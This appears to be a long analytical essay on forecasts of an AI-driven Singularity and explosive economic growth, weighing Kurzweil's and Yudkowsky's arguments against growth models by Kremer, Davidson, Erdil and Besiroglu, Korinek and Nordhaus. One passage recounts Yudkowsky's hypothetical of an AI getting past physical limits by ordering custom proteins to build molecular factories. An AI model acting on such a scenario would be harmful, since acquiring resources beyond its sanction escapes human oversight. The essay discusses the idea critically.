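The first premise rests on a long record of growth in computing speed per unit of cost. According to Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the article. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the curve. It projects that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one brain around 2023, that the same power will cost one cent by 2037, and that $1,000 will buy the power of ten billion brains around 2049. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has also forecast that AI will be able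 to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

An error in the estimate for the brain would make little difference to these dates. Kurzweil allows that simulating every neuron and connection in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more than that estimate. But the appendix's dates imply that computing per dollar doubles about every ten months, so as long as this exponential growth continues, a thousandfold error would delay the milestones by only about eight years.

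Kurzweil also has a growth model of a kind, but its subject is computing. In the appendix, V is the computing power that a given sum buys, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the resources that society devotes to computing:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

In Kurzweil's model, better knowledge makes better computers, which help to produce more knowledge. Growing resources speed up this loop, so knowledge grows double-exponentially. The equations leave out the economy and assume that resources for computing grow at a constant percentage rate, c₄, whatever computers become able to do. Kurzweil states separately that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially, but he doesn't derive this. So even taken at face value, the model doesn't predict an explosion of economic output.

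The weakest step in the argument is the one from computing power to intelligence. Yudkowsky, who shares Kurzweil's expectation of far superhuman AI, considers it "entirely pointless" to predict AI's arrival by graphing the growth of computing, because better algorithms keep changing what a given computer can do. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a chess rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor performing 2.4 billion. A given amount of computing does not correspond to a fixed level of skill, so a billionfold increase in computing need not make computers a billion times better at any task.

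Kurzweil's estimates of future progress have a similar gap. He writes that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster would achieve a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone would account for the century, but only if progress depends only on thinking time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the milder claim that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That also depends on how much technological progress consists of research that AI can speed up.

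### Why past growth may be a poor guide

An economist might reply that growth models exist to fill these gaps, since past data can show how much research it takes to raise output. Yudkowsky's answer began as a disagreement with Kurzweil. He asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, kept the same slope even after $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil replied that superhuman machines would supply the effort needed to sustain the trend.

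Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend as the cause and the engineers as the effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the usual doubling time of 18 months would keep shrinking, as in Moravec's equations. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that faster engineers should push progress above the old trend, not to make a realistic forecast.

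The economist Robert Lucas stated the general principle that a statistical pattern can fail when the conditions behind it change, so forecasters should model the causes. In the decades before 1976, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. This held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship shifted.

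Yudkowsky argues that throughout economic history, every technology came from human brains of roughly the same size and design. Societies could use the gains from farming, science and computers to get more researchers or better tools, but not larger or faster brains. Estimates of how research effort turns into progress describe a world with this restriction. Minds that run as software could be copied, sped up and redesigned. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and Yudkowsky calculates that thinking a million times faster than people do is physically possible. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, so engineers who thought that fast would probably not still need 18 months to design the next chip.

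Yudkowsky also offers some evidence that better minds bring large returns. Over five million years of human evolution, brains grew only about fourfold, and later improvements did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. This counts against the idea that each further gain in intelligence needs vastly more effort or hardware. But evolution selected for surviving offspring, not scientific output, and he admits that the returns are hard to quantify.

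Recent modelling partly supports his complaint. Ord observes that many current models of self-improving AI track how much AI labour a given amount of computing yields, not how intelligent each system is. They therefore describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, which remains to be modelled. If AI systems can also become more intelligent, these models may underestimate what happens.

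The argument weakens one common objection to a Singularity, because two centuries without 30% growth can't rule it out if the minds doing the research are about to change. But the same reasoning undermines forecasts of an explosion that extend a long historical acceleration, as well as Kurzweil's curve, which also tracks progress made by human engineers. Yudkowsky applies it even-handedly. He thinks the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a debate about takeoff, claims to know "too much" when he forecasts that the world economy's doubling time will fall to between a month and a year.

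Yudkowsky offers no alternative growth rate. He concedes that his model makes only "vague qualitative predictions" and that he lacked the data for anything more precise. He is confident that faster, larger and better-designed minds all push progress "way up", but the question is how far. A rise in growth from 2% to either 4% or 100% would break with the past.

The argument also doesn't justify doing without models. Lucas wanted economists to build models from causes that would stay stable when policy changed. Yudkowsky likewise proposed writing down explicit curves for the returns on investing in intelligence, so that each side would have to state which past observations would prove it wrong. He objects to parameters estimated from human researchers, which is a good reason to widen the range of a growth forecast in both directions, but not to be confident of a Singularity.

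### Minds or tools

Other critics doubt that individual minds matter as much as these arguments assume. "Intelligence" can mean a person's mental abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Putting a spacecraft on the Moon takes more than mental ability. It also takes factories, fuel, instruments, organisations and knowledge that millions of people have built up over centuries. Machines that surpass individual mental ability should set off an explosion if that ability is the main limit on progress, but if it is one limit among many, the others will remain and growth may continue much as before.

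History seems to favour the second picture. People had brains at least as large as ours 20,000 years ago, but almost no economic growth. Since then, people have built up tools, institutions and shared knowledge. They have also used tools to make better tools for centuries, so the whole economy has long been slowly improving itself. Computers have outdone people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

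Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection, that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from having crossed a threshold, such as language, that lets knowledge accumulate. If so, the gain happened only once, and we should not expect an AI with a better brain to repeat it. He replies that people may have only just crossed the threshold. Humans pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy a complete skill and share it among thousands of AIs as capable as Einstein. The printing press suggests that better ways of sharing knowledge can still bring large gains long after the invention of writing. Yudkowsky also doubts that culture can substitute for ability, because chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra.

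The historical evidence for the importance of tools is also weaker than it looks. Brains barely changed over those 20,000 years, so we can't tell from that period what better brains would have achieved. Slowing growth in the computer age is weak evidence too, since people still had to do everything that computers could not. An advanced AI could also learn from the whole written record and work in large teams of copies, so it would inherit much of what the critics mean by culture.

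It would not inherit the physical part in the same way, because copying an engineer's mind does not copy the chip factory, the power station or the customers' trust. Yudkowsky imagines an AI escaping this limit by learning to predict how proteins fold, then ordering custom proteins from laboratories and using them to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no molecular factories followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, since AlphaFold was a specialised program and not the general intelligence he had in mind. But it shows how much practical work can remain after AI solves a famous intellectual problem.

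### The mathematical results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), though credit for the method is disputed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

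People who already accepted Good's argument can reasonably see these results as confirmation. Mathematical research is among the purest intellectual activities, and machines have now surpassed the best humans at important parts of it. They did so with thousands of copies working together at a speed no human team could match, which also fits Yudkowsky's description.

The results count most heavily against what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, engineers build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves little because the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies achieve only slightly more than one. Large teams of AI agents are now making hard discoveries. This is strong evidence that AI becomes very capable, but weaker evidence that AI research speeds itself up, since a theorem about fluids does not make the next AI system better.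 The evaluation group METR has measured how well AI can do AI research, and those measurements bear more directly on whether it speeds itself up.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to fast machines, because the problem is stated exactly, a computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Nobody has to wait for a patient to recover or a crop to ripen. Yudkowsky's calculation of a millionfold speed-up likewise applies only to thinking that doesn't depend on the outside world, and he acknowledges that sensors and machinery tend to improve more slowly than computers. The 88 hours therefore measure how fast AI can work when almost nothing else slows it down.

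Most of the economy is different. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) describes one possible future in which AI takes over the economy and another in which it transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others largely unaffected. He finds the second slightly more plausible at present, though he says nobody can tell for sure. The same post reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The copy his American publisher sent by mail took six weeks to arrive, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, even though anyone with an internet connection could by then download shelves of books in minutes.

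## Growth models in which output could explode

The arguments of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil do not establish how large any economic effect would be. Other researchers have tried to calculate it, and some arrive at growth of 15%, 30% or more a year, so the dispute over the Singularity is not simply between enthusiasts and quantitative researchers. Some of these researchers extend the long historical record of growth. Others change standard economic theory only by adding a kind of worker that investment can produce.

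### The long acceleration

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) began with the observation that inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million use it. A larger population has more potential inventors, so technology should improve faster for everyone. Kremer also adopted Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limited population for most of history. When people learned to grow more food, their numbers rose until income per head fell back to its earlier level.

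These two assumptions are enough to produce hyperbolic growth. Let N be population and A technology. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = cN

Output is AN^a, where a is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is therefore A/N^(1−a). If population always adjusts to keep this constant, it must grow 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, which gives

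dN/dt = [c/(1−a)] N²

The growth exponent p is 2, so the percentage growth rate doubles each time population doubles. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years, some of which are shown below.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
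| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Between 1700 and 1960, population rose fivefold and its growth rate sixfold, close to the prediction. The fit is looser over longer periods, and population stagnated or fell in some centuries, as during the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact and found that those that started with larger populations later had faster growth in technology and population. This comparison is useful because a general tendency for growth to speed up over time couldn't explain the result.

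The pattern ended in the second half of the twentieth century, when growth slowed. Under the simple equation, a population growing at 2% a year in 1960 would have become infinite around 2010.

Kremer's equation describes population. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead examined gross world product, the total output of all countries. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a hyperbola to estimates of this total since 10,000 BC. If the curve continues, output becomes infinite by 2047. In Roodman's data, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only a few decades away.

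But recent growth doesn't fit the curve well. The dates for 0.03% and 0.3% lie close to a hyperbola with p = 1.5 that becomes infinite in 2047. On that hyperbola, the world economy would grow by almost 10% in 2026, about three times its actual rate.

Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted a different shape to a similar record. Hanson divided the past two million years into three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady exponential rate. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. At 3% annual growth, output doubles every 23 years. A hundredfold speed-up would make it double every 12 weeks and grow nearly twentyfold in a year.

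This forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones, but three modes provide only two jumps to learn from. Hanson's curve also includes no cause for the jumps. On a hyperbola, the size of the economy determines how fast it grows next, whereas steady growth within a mode can't be used to predict when the next mode will begin.

### How far to trust the record

The figures behind these curves are weak before about 1800, and they overlap. Hanson adapted a series from Brad DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998), which used Kremer's population figures and Angus Maddison's income estimates. Maddison's estimates begin only in 1820, so DeLong relied on assumptions for earlier years. One version assumed that income per head in Asia and Africa stayed constant from 1500 to 1820, and another assumed a fixed relationship between income and population growth.

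Kremer in turn took many of his population figures from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison's later work also draws heavily on that book for every estimate before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. Early output in such series is largely population multiplied by an assumed income per person, so a curve that fits output provides little independent evidence for one that fits population.

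In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones calls data from before the nineteenth century low quality but still considers it certain that growth accelerated. He reasons that American income per head is about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years, so if income had always grown that fast, Americans before about 1790 would have had too little to live on. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of history, though this argument doesn't show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or jumped in the nineteenth century.

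Jones objects to inferring a future tenfold rise in growth from a past one, because the ratio depends on the starting figure. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero. A more reliable fact is that growth has risen by about three percentage points, and nobody has observed a rise of thirty. Davidson agrees that the ratio is fragile but imagines two economists arguing in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so 3% is possible. The other, who replies that history supports a rise of only another 0.3 points, would have been wrong, since growth later reached about 3%.

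Davidson's reply is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but no reason to expect it. He says the tenfold argument is far from proof. Jones thinks 30% growth is very unlikely, partly because 25 years of it would make people several hundred times richer. Davidson responds that average world income would rise a hundredfold if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, and that this would take about 18 years at 30% growth. He thinks such a rise would need little new infrastructure, but this is doubtful because rich people spend a lot on large houses and desirable land.

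### Why labour matters so much

Davidson uses one theory to explain both the long acceleration and its end. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K (such as machines and buildings) and labour L:

Y = A K^0.3 L^0.7

Doubling capital and labour doubles output, because a second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers produces as much as the first. The second factory can use the first one's designs, so it needs no new inventions. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, since the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

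Growth accelerates if higher output expands enough of these inputs. Suppose investment makes some of them grow at a rate g, and that output rises by d% when those inputs rise by 1%. Research spending, a fixed share of output, also grows at g. Technology then improves at a rate rg, where r is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research. Adding the two effects gives

growth of output = (r + d)g

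If r + d equals 1, output grows as fast as its inputs and growth is steady. If the sum is below 1, output grows more slowly than its inputs and growth from this source fades. If it is above 1, output grows faster than its inputs, which leaves more to invest, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

The value of r comes from an equation for research, where R is research effort:

(dA/dt)/A = cR^λ A^(−β)

Here λ measures how well progress scales with effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of r ≈ 0.32 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on US data. At that value, growth accelerates if d is above 0.68.

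Before about 1880, extra output allowed more people to survive, so capital and labour grew with output, but land did not. Kremer suggests that land accounts for between a tenth and a third of production, so d would have been roughly 0.7 to 0.9, enough for acceleration if r was at least as high as it is now. In the demographic transition that followed, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer produced more workers. With capital as the only input that investment could expand, d was about 0.3 and r + d about 0.6, too low for growth to keep accelerating.

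Kremer's fuller model explains this change. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so income per head gradually rises as technological progress speeds up. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth falls. Since then, ideas have become harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown enough to offset this, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year. The same theory implies that, without AI, growth will slow as population growth does, and Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible.

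AI would restore the link between output and labour. Firms can't produce more people, but they can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system. If AI workers can do everything people do, investment expands labour as well as capital, so d equals 1 and r + d equals 1.32. The argument requires only that AI can replace people at every task for a reasonable price, not that it is more intelligent than they are.

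Aghion and his co-authors found that in an economy where machines perform every task, growth would accelerate even without extra research. The growth rate rises in proportion to the level of technology, so if technology improves by a steady 1% a year, growth of 5% becomes 10% after about 70 years. Adding the feedback through research makes this gradual acceleration hyperbolic.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that institutions may explain past growth better than population and ideas do, in which case adding workers might raise growth less. The mechanism also doesn't ensure that growth becomes explosive soon. With d = 1, r = 0.32 and λ = 1, the equations give a growth exponent p of only about 1.24. An economy that starts out growing at 3% a year would then take about 125 years to reach 30%, while one that starts at 10% would take under 30 years. The timing therefore depends heavily on how much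 growth jumps when AI workers first arrive.

### Three routes to explosive growth

In their review for the research group Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth. One is the feedback through research. Another is the speed at which AI workers could multiply, even if technology stopped improving. To estimate this speed, they assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 operations a second. The computing power for one such worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If a fifth of output went into building capital and AI workers, the economy would grow by about 30% a year.

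The cost of an AI worker is the most important assumption in this calculation. Growth is 6% if each one costs $150,000 and 150% if each costs $1,500. The higher cost is quite possible, since another estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times as large. But Erdil and Besiroglu note that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so eight years of progress would make up for a tenfold error. They leave out wear and obsolescence, the cost of the robots many jobs would need, and any rise in chip prices as demand soars. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

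Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation also treats a larger AI workforce much like a larger population. But when a population doubles, there are twice as many people to use twice the output. If the AI workforce grows while the number of people stays fixed, each person would have to consume more or better things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't also speed up research, but they reply that most people could consume far more before they matched the richest people in their own country.

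The third driver is a burst of growth while automation spreads. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, and people move to the remaining 10%. Each remaining task then has ten times as many workers. If the cheap tasks can also partly replace the scarce ones, output rises further, reaching 100 times its starting level in Erdil and Besiroglu's central example. That is 58% growth a year if it takes ten years, or 26%, just short of explosive, if it takes 20. The burst would end once automation was complete.

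The example depends on what share of tasks remains unautomated and how easily cheap tasks can replace scarce ones. If half of all tasks remain unautomated, the same formula gives only a fourfold rise, or 15% a year over a decade. The example also assumes practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, so more chips would have to be built before AI labour could be that abundant.

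### Nine objections and the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine reasons why AI that can do most human work might not cause explosive growth. They rate each objection in words such as "unlikely", and the table shows the probabilities they assign to those words.

| Possible obstacle | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The potential gains make lasting worldwide limits hard to maintain | 10–33% |
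| Land, energy or capital runs short | Sunlight provides about 1,000 times current energy use, and cities cover under 2% of habitable land | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth would still surge late on | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter | 10–33% |
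| Official statistics miss the growth | Counting free online content would add only about 0.03 points a year to US growth | 10–33% |
| Ideas are harder to find than expected | Cheap AI workers could raise output without faster research | 1–10% |
| Customers prefer human providers | This probably applies to only 5–10% of current tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace human labour in general | 1–10% |
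| Physical laws limit output | The economy is still very far from those limits | 1–10% |

As historical evidence against regulation as an obstacle, they note that Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but had given up by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to contain a profitable technology, though banning exports is different from restricting use at home. For shortages, they roughly counted how often new obstacles had appeared as growth accelerated, and estimated a 40% chance that one would appear in time to prevent explosive growth. They lowered this estimate after looking at land, energy and capital individually. The ratings are judgements, and several depend on how easily AI's output can replace work that humans still do, which is the main point on which sceptical economists disagree.

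Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, at least one of them might well do so. If they were independent, the ratings would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true chance is higher than independence implies, because the obstacles share causes. For example, AI that is very good at solving problems would probably find ways around several of them.

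Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence because the models are being used far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Elsewhere in the paper, they give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century. Both estimates can hold only if near-complete automation is very likely, and they refer to other work for that claim.

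Davidson is more cautious. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He also examined a survey of experts on long-run growth, all of whom thought it at least 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. They had seen growth figures only for the twentieth century and were not asked to consider advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could replace labour.

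### Models with growth rates and dates

The theory of AI workers doesn't specify when they will arrive, so predicting growth for a particular year requires further assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an early example from 2001, in which Hanson used a standard growth model. Machines first take the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which Hanson assumed computing would improve. That assumption largely determines the result, because once computers do the work, the workforce grows as fast as computing does.

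Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, which Cunningham summarises, ranks tasks by how much computing they require. As computing grows exponentially, machines take over harder and harder tasks. If task difficulty has an upper limit, they eventually take over all of them. If full automation arrives within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold to 18% a year and wages fall by around 85%. If it arrives within five years, growth rises sooner but only slightly higher, to about 19% a year, which doubles output every four years.

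The high growth figure depends on the assumption that task difficulty has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh also consider a business-as-usual case in which there are always harder tasks, so machines never take over all work. Their production function makes tasks hard to substitute for one another, so scarce human work can limit growth until automation is complete. The high growth figure therefore describes what happens if AI can do every task, and the model can't be used to test whether AI will reach that point.

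Epoch's GATE model, published in 2025 with Erdil as lead author, also makes automation depend on computing, but it includes the decision to invest in AI, which a hypothetical planner makes for the long-run benefit of households. The best level of AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. In Cunningham's summary, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, although in another result it is 12% with 40% automated.

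Actual investment was far below this level. Real investors don't know whether AI will pay off, and they can't direct the world's savings as the planner does. The default result for 2035 therefore depends heavily on a rush of spending that did not begin on time. Erdil thinks such growth will take more than a decade to arrive in the United States, and he is unsure about the model itself. The model's developers intended it more for qualitative insights than for precise forecasts. Erdil's doubts are consistent with his roughly even odds for explosive growth this century, since 2100 allows far more time than 2035.

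The most recent of these models comes from an institute at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out what three paths for AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
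| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, and even there growth is about half the rate that counts as explosive. The scenarios differ almost entirely because of the first three rows, whose values the researchers assumed. The productivity gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is roughly proportional to the product of those three figures. That product is 20 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and so is the effect on GDP.

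The effect on GDP also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If capital responds weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the path without AI, instead of 32%. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, GDP is 43% above that path.

The 15.4% growth rate is transitional, like Erdil and Besiroglu's burst from automation. In this model, AI affects only cognitive work, about 62% of what people do, so this source of growth would run out once AI had spread through all cognitive work. The researchers stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Their model includes research, but five years is too short for it to matter much. Even in the extreme scenario, better research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

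The model also leaves out the feedback that could cause an explosion, because new ideas don't make AI itself more capable. Korinek and colleagues state that it therefore cannot produce a singularity, and that their assumptions about how productive AI becomes already include any gains from self-improving AI. Anthropic's plain-language guide to the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the work considered that scenario a thought experiment, while others argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

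Korinek and colleagues also used the model to estimate the growth implied by the public's beliefs about AI. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. Among the 3,259 who answered every question the model needed, the median implied growth rate for 2030 was 5.3%, and a quarter gave answers implying about 10% or more. Averaged over 2025–2029, the newer answers would imply roughly 3.6%, well above the 2.4% that the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. Under this model's assumptions, many people may therefore hold beliefs about AI that would lead to faster growth than they predict.

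## Why many economists doubt double-digit growth soon

In the models with the fastest growth, machines do all or nearly all of the work. Many economists accept the mathematics but doubt that it describes the next 10 or 15 years. Their main reason is that a few slow or scarce inputs, called bottlenecks, can hold back a whole economy even when AI makes everything else cheap. A bottleneck limits output less when other inputs can easily replace it.

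### How bottlenecks work

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose an economy has two equally weighted inputs, machine work M and human work H. A standard formula for its output is

Y = [½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H)

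If machine work (M) and human work (H) both start at 1, output is also 1. If AI then makes machine work ten times as plentiful while human work stays fixed, output rises to 1.8. However plentiful machine work becomes, 1/M can only shrink toward zero, so output never exceeds 2.

The ceiling disappears when σ is 1 or more. Above 1, the economy could even produce something without any human work.

| Machine work | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
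|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The example assumes that the amount of human work on the bottleneck is fixed. If machines take over tasks that people used to do, those people can move to the remaining half of the tasks, which then has twice as many workers. Output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Erdil and Besiroglu include this movement of workers when they calculate a burst of growth, which is one reason their figures are so high.

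A hundredfold increase in machine work cuts its share of total spending from 50% to 1% if σ = 0.5, but raises it to 91% if σ = 2. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it, a pattern economists call "cost disease". *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* concludes that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

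Quiggin's doubts about Kurzweil's Singularity likewise concern the demand for cheaper computing. As computing gets cheaper, it becomes a larger part of the economy only if people buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. With the cost of a computation falling by 53% a year, buyers have to more than double their use every year to keep spending level.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as one would expect if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are also mostly below 1, averaging about 0.3 in one review and ranging from 0.4 to 0.7 in other recent work.

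Jones and Tonetti also derive a simple formula for the most that AI could add by perfecting one part of the economy. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP and its productivity becomes infinite, GDP is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ = 0.5. Cognitive labour accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making it unlimited would raise GDP by less than 20% if σ = 0.3, by 50% if σ = 0.5, and more than threefold if σ = 0.75. These figures are based on displaced cognitive workers remaining idle. If they moved into physical jobs and were equally productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%, which is less than the economy normally grows in two decades.

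### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether economic statistics show any sign of an approaching Singularity. His model combines labour, which hardly grows, with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The economy reinvests a constant share of its output.

If σ is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. It then produces more information capital, at a rate that rises as the technology improves. In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and σ is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely high after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. If σ is below 1, better computers eventually make no difference to growth.

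Consumers could also raise growth by shifting their spending towards products that improve quickly. Nordhaus tested this with US data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Spending tended to shift slightly away from the products whose prices fell fastest, which reduced growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift the other way could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving products, so it would not produce a Singularity.

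His main tests concern production. The results below come from the 2017 revision of the paper.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable evidence either way | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year over 2000–2014 | Negative |
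| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, though computer equipment's share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

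The last test checks whether official statistics miss improvements in technology. If computers were improving faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, and even the two positive results put it far away. He defined it as growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the recent trend, he calculated that capital would reach that share around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to make up 80% of all capital.

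More recent figures have not overturned this result. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of private business income at 42% in 2023. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, it would reach 80% in about 2104. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on total productivity appeared small so far, and that a recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman sees early signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

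Hanson responded to the first version of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought the paper set a good standard but called its model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity", and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better. He also noted that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model without any change in the rate of innovation. The model therefore can't be used to test the idea that AI will speed up research.

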